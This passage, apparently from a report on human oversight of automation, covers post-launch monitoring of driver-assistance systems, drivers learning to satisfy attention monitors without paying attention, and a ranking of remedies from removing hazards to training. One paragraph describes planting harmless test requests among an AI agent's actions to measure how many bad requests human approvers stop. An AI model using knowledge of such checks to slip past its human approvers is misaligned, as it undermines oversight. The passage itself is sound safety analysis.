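- They use the system on roads or at speeds that the trial did not cover.
- A software update changes what the system can do or how it fails.
- Failures become so rare that drivers no longer expect them.
- The car passes to people who differ from the original buyers, such as those who hire it for a day.

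EUCAR asks developers to check after launch for misuse, loss of driving skill and other long-term effects. UN Regulation 171 has a section on monitoring driver assistance in operation. Software updates can also make consumer test results out of date. Tough reports that one car earned a better Euro NCAP grade for assisted driving after an over-the-air update. The scheme tested assistance only on motorway-like roads, although drivers could use it wherever the car allowed.

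Organisations that rely on people to approve an AI agent's actions can insert harmless test requests that look dangerous. This shows how many bad requests people stop. But if the tests are frequent or easy to recognise, people will learn to spot the tests instead of the real problems.

### What driver monitoring improves

The evidence that driver monitoring changes where drivers look and what they do with their hands is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them intervene in time. For example, reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road, but many still hit the obstacle.

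Drivers can also learn to satisfy the monitor without paying more attention. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who used Autopilot for about a month. They soon learned to respond to the first reminder, so fewer reminders escalated, but around the time of the reminders they also looked away more and did more things unrelated to driving. The sample was too small to estimate how common this is.

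Even a perfect monitor cannot give drivers more time to react. In the earlier silent-failure example, if we assume that inattentive drivers never avoid the crash, a monitor that raised the share of attentive drivers from 80 to 95 per cent would raise the share who avoid it only from about 30 to 35 per cent.

Monitoring is most useful when the car acts on the result, for example by slowing down and stopping if the driver remains unresponsive, because this protects people even when a reminder fails. Its drawbacks are that it needs cameras, gives false alarms and collects sensitive data about drivers. Drivers may also cover the camera or switch the system off if it annoys them.

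### Choosing a remedy

If people cannot control an event, the strongest remedy is to remove the hazard. A company that runs a driverless shuttle could fence off its route so that pedestrians cannot step in front of it. A carmaker could limit the motor so that a software fault cannot cause a dangerous surge. But fences are expensive and divide neighbourhoods, and some hazards are inseparable from a useful function, as when a system that can steer a car can also steer it the wrong way. Removing that function would also remove its benefits, including the prevention of any crashes it would have avoided.

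Where the hazard remains, the system can be designed to reach a safe state by itself. In the silent-failure example, the car would detect the stationary vehicle and brake, whatever the driver was doing. This requires better sensors, and backups that still work after a fault. It can also create new dangers, such as needless emergency stops. If automatic braking activated wrongly once in every 10,000 hours of driving, the fleet of a million cars would make 40,000 such stops a year, ten times the number of steering failures in the earlier calculation. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking to avoid needless stops. Aircraft cannot stop in flight, so their systems have to shut off the faulty function and leave the pilots with an aircraft they can fly.

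Narrowing the operational design domain is usually cheaper and can be very effective. If the car in the example drove at 72 km/h instead of 108, 90 per cent of drivers could stop in time, up from 37 per cent. But a 30-kilometre trip would take 25 minutes instead of 17, and a slow car on a fast motorway may be hit from behind. The system should enforce its own limits. Westerhuis and colleagues found that drivers could use most systems outside their intended domain, and suggested that preventing this would be better than telling drivers not to.

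An earlier and clearer warning gives the person more time, but they still have to respond. In the example, two extra seconds would raise the share of drivers who stop in time from 37 to 84 per cent, if they responded as quickly to the warning as to the hazard. At 108 km/h, the car would have to detect the obstacle from 60 metres further away, so this works better for predictable events than for sudden ones. Too many false alarms lead people to ignore the warnings or turn the system off.

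Keeping the person active, through shared steering or periods of manual control, can reduce the time they need to respond. The main drawback is that people get less relief from the task, and that relief is often why they bought the automation. They may also dislike a wheel that pushes back, and some participants in the steering study felt less responsible when the car seemed to force them into a movement.

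Training comes last because it changes neither the hazard nor the time available. It can help people recognise a failure and practise the response, which is useful when the task is achievable. Airlines can send pilots to a simulator regularly, but a carmaker has little control over who drives the car after the first owner. EUCAR lists dealer courses, online lessons and material inside the car as possible methods. One hour of training for each driver of a million cars would take at least a million hours, and drivers would need refreshers as they forgot what they had learned.

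Engineers can combine these remedies. A slower car with a louder warning may be controllable even if neither change would have been enough alone. Engineers should then repeat the trial, because the earlier results apply only to the earlier design.

Manuals and disclaimers are not on this list. A manual can explain a limitation or the correct response, which helps drivers who read it, remember it and have time to use it. Telling drivers they are responsible does not help them notice an obstacle sooner or stop in a shorter distance. George and colleagues observed that telling participants about their responsibility seemed to be enough to make them accept it, even where the system's limitations may have made it hard to fulfil.
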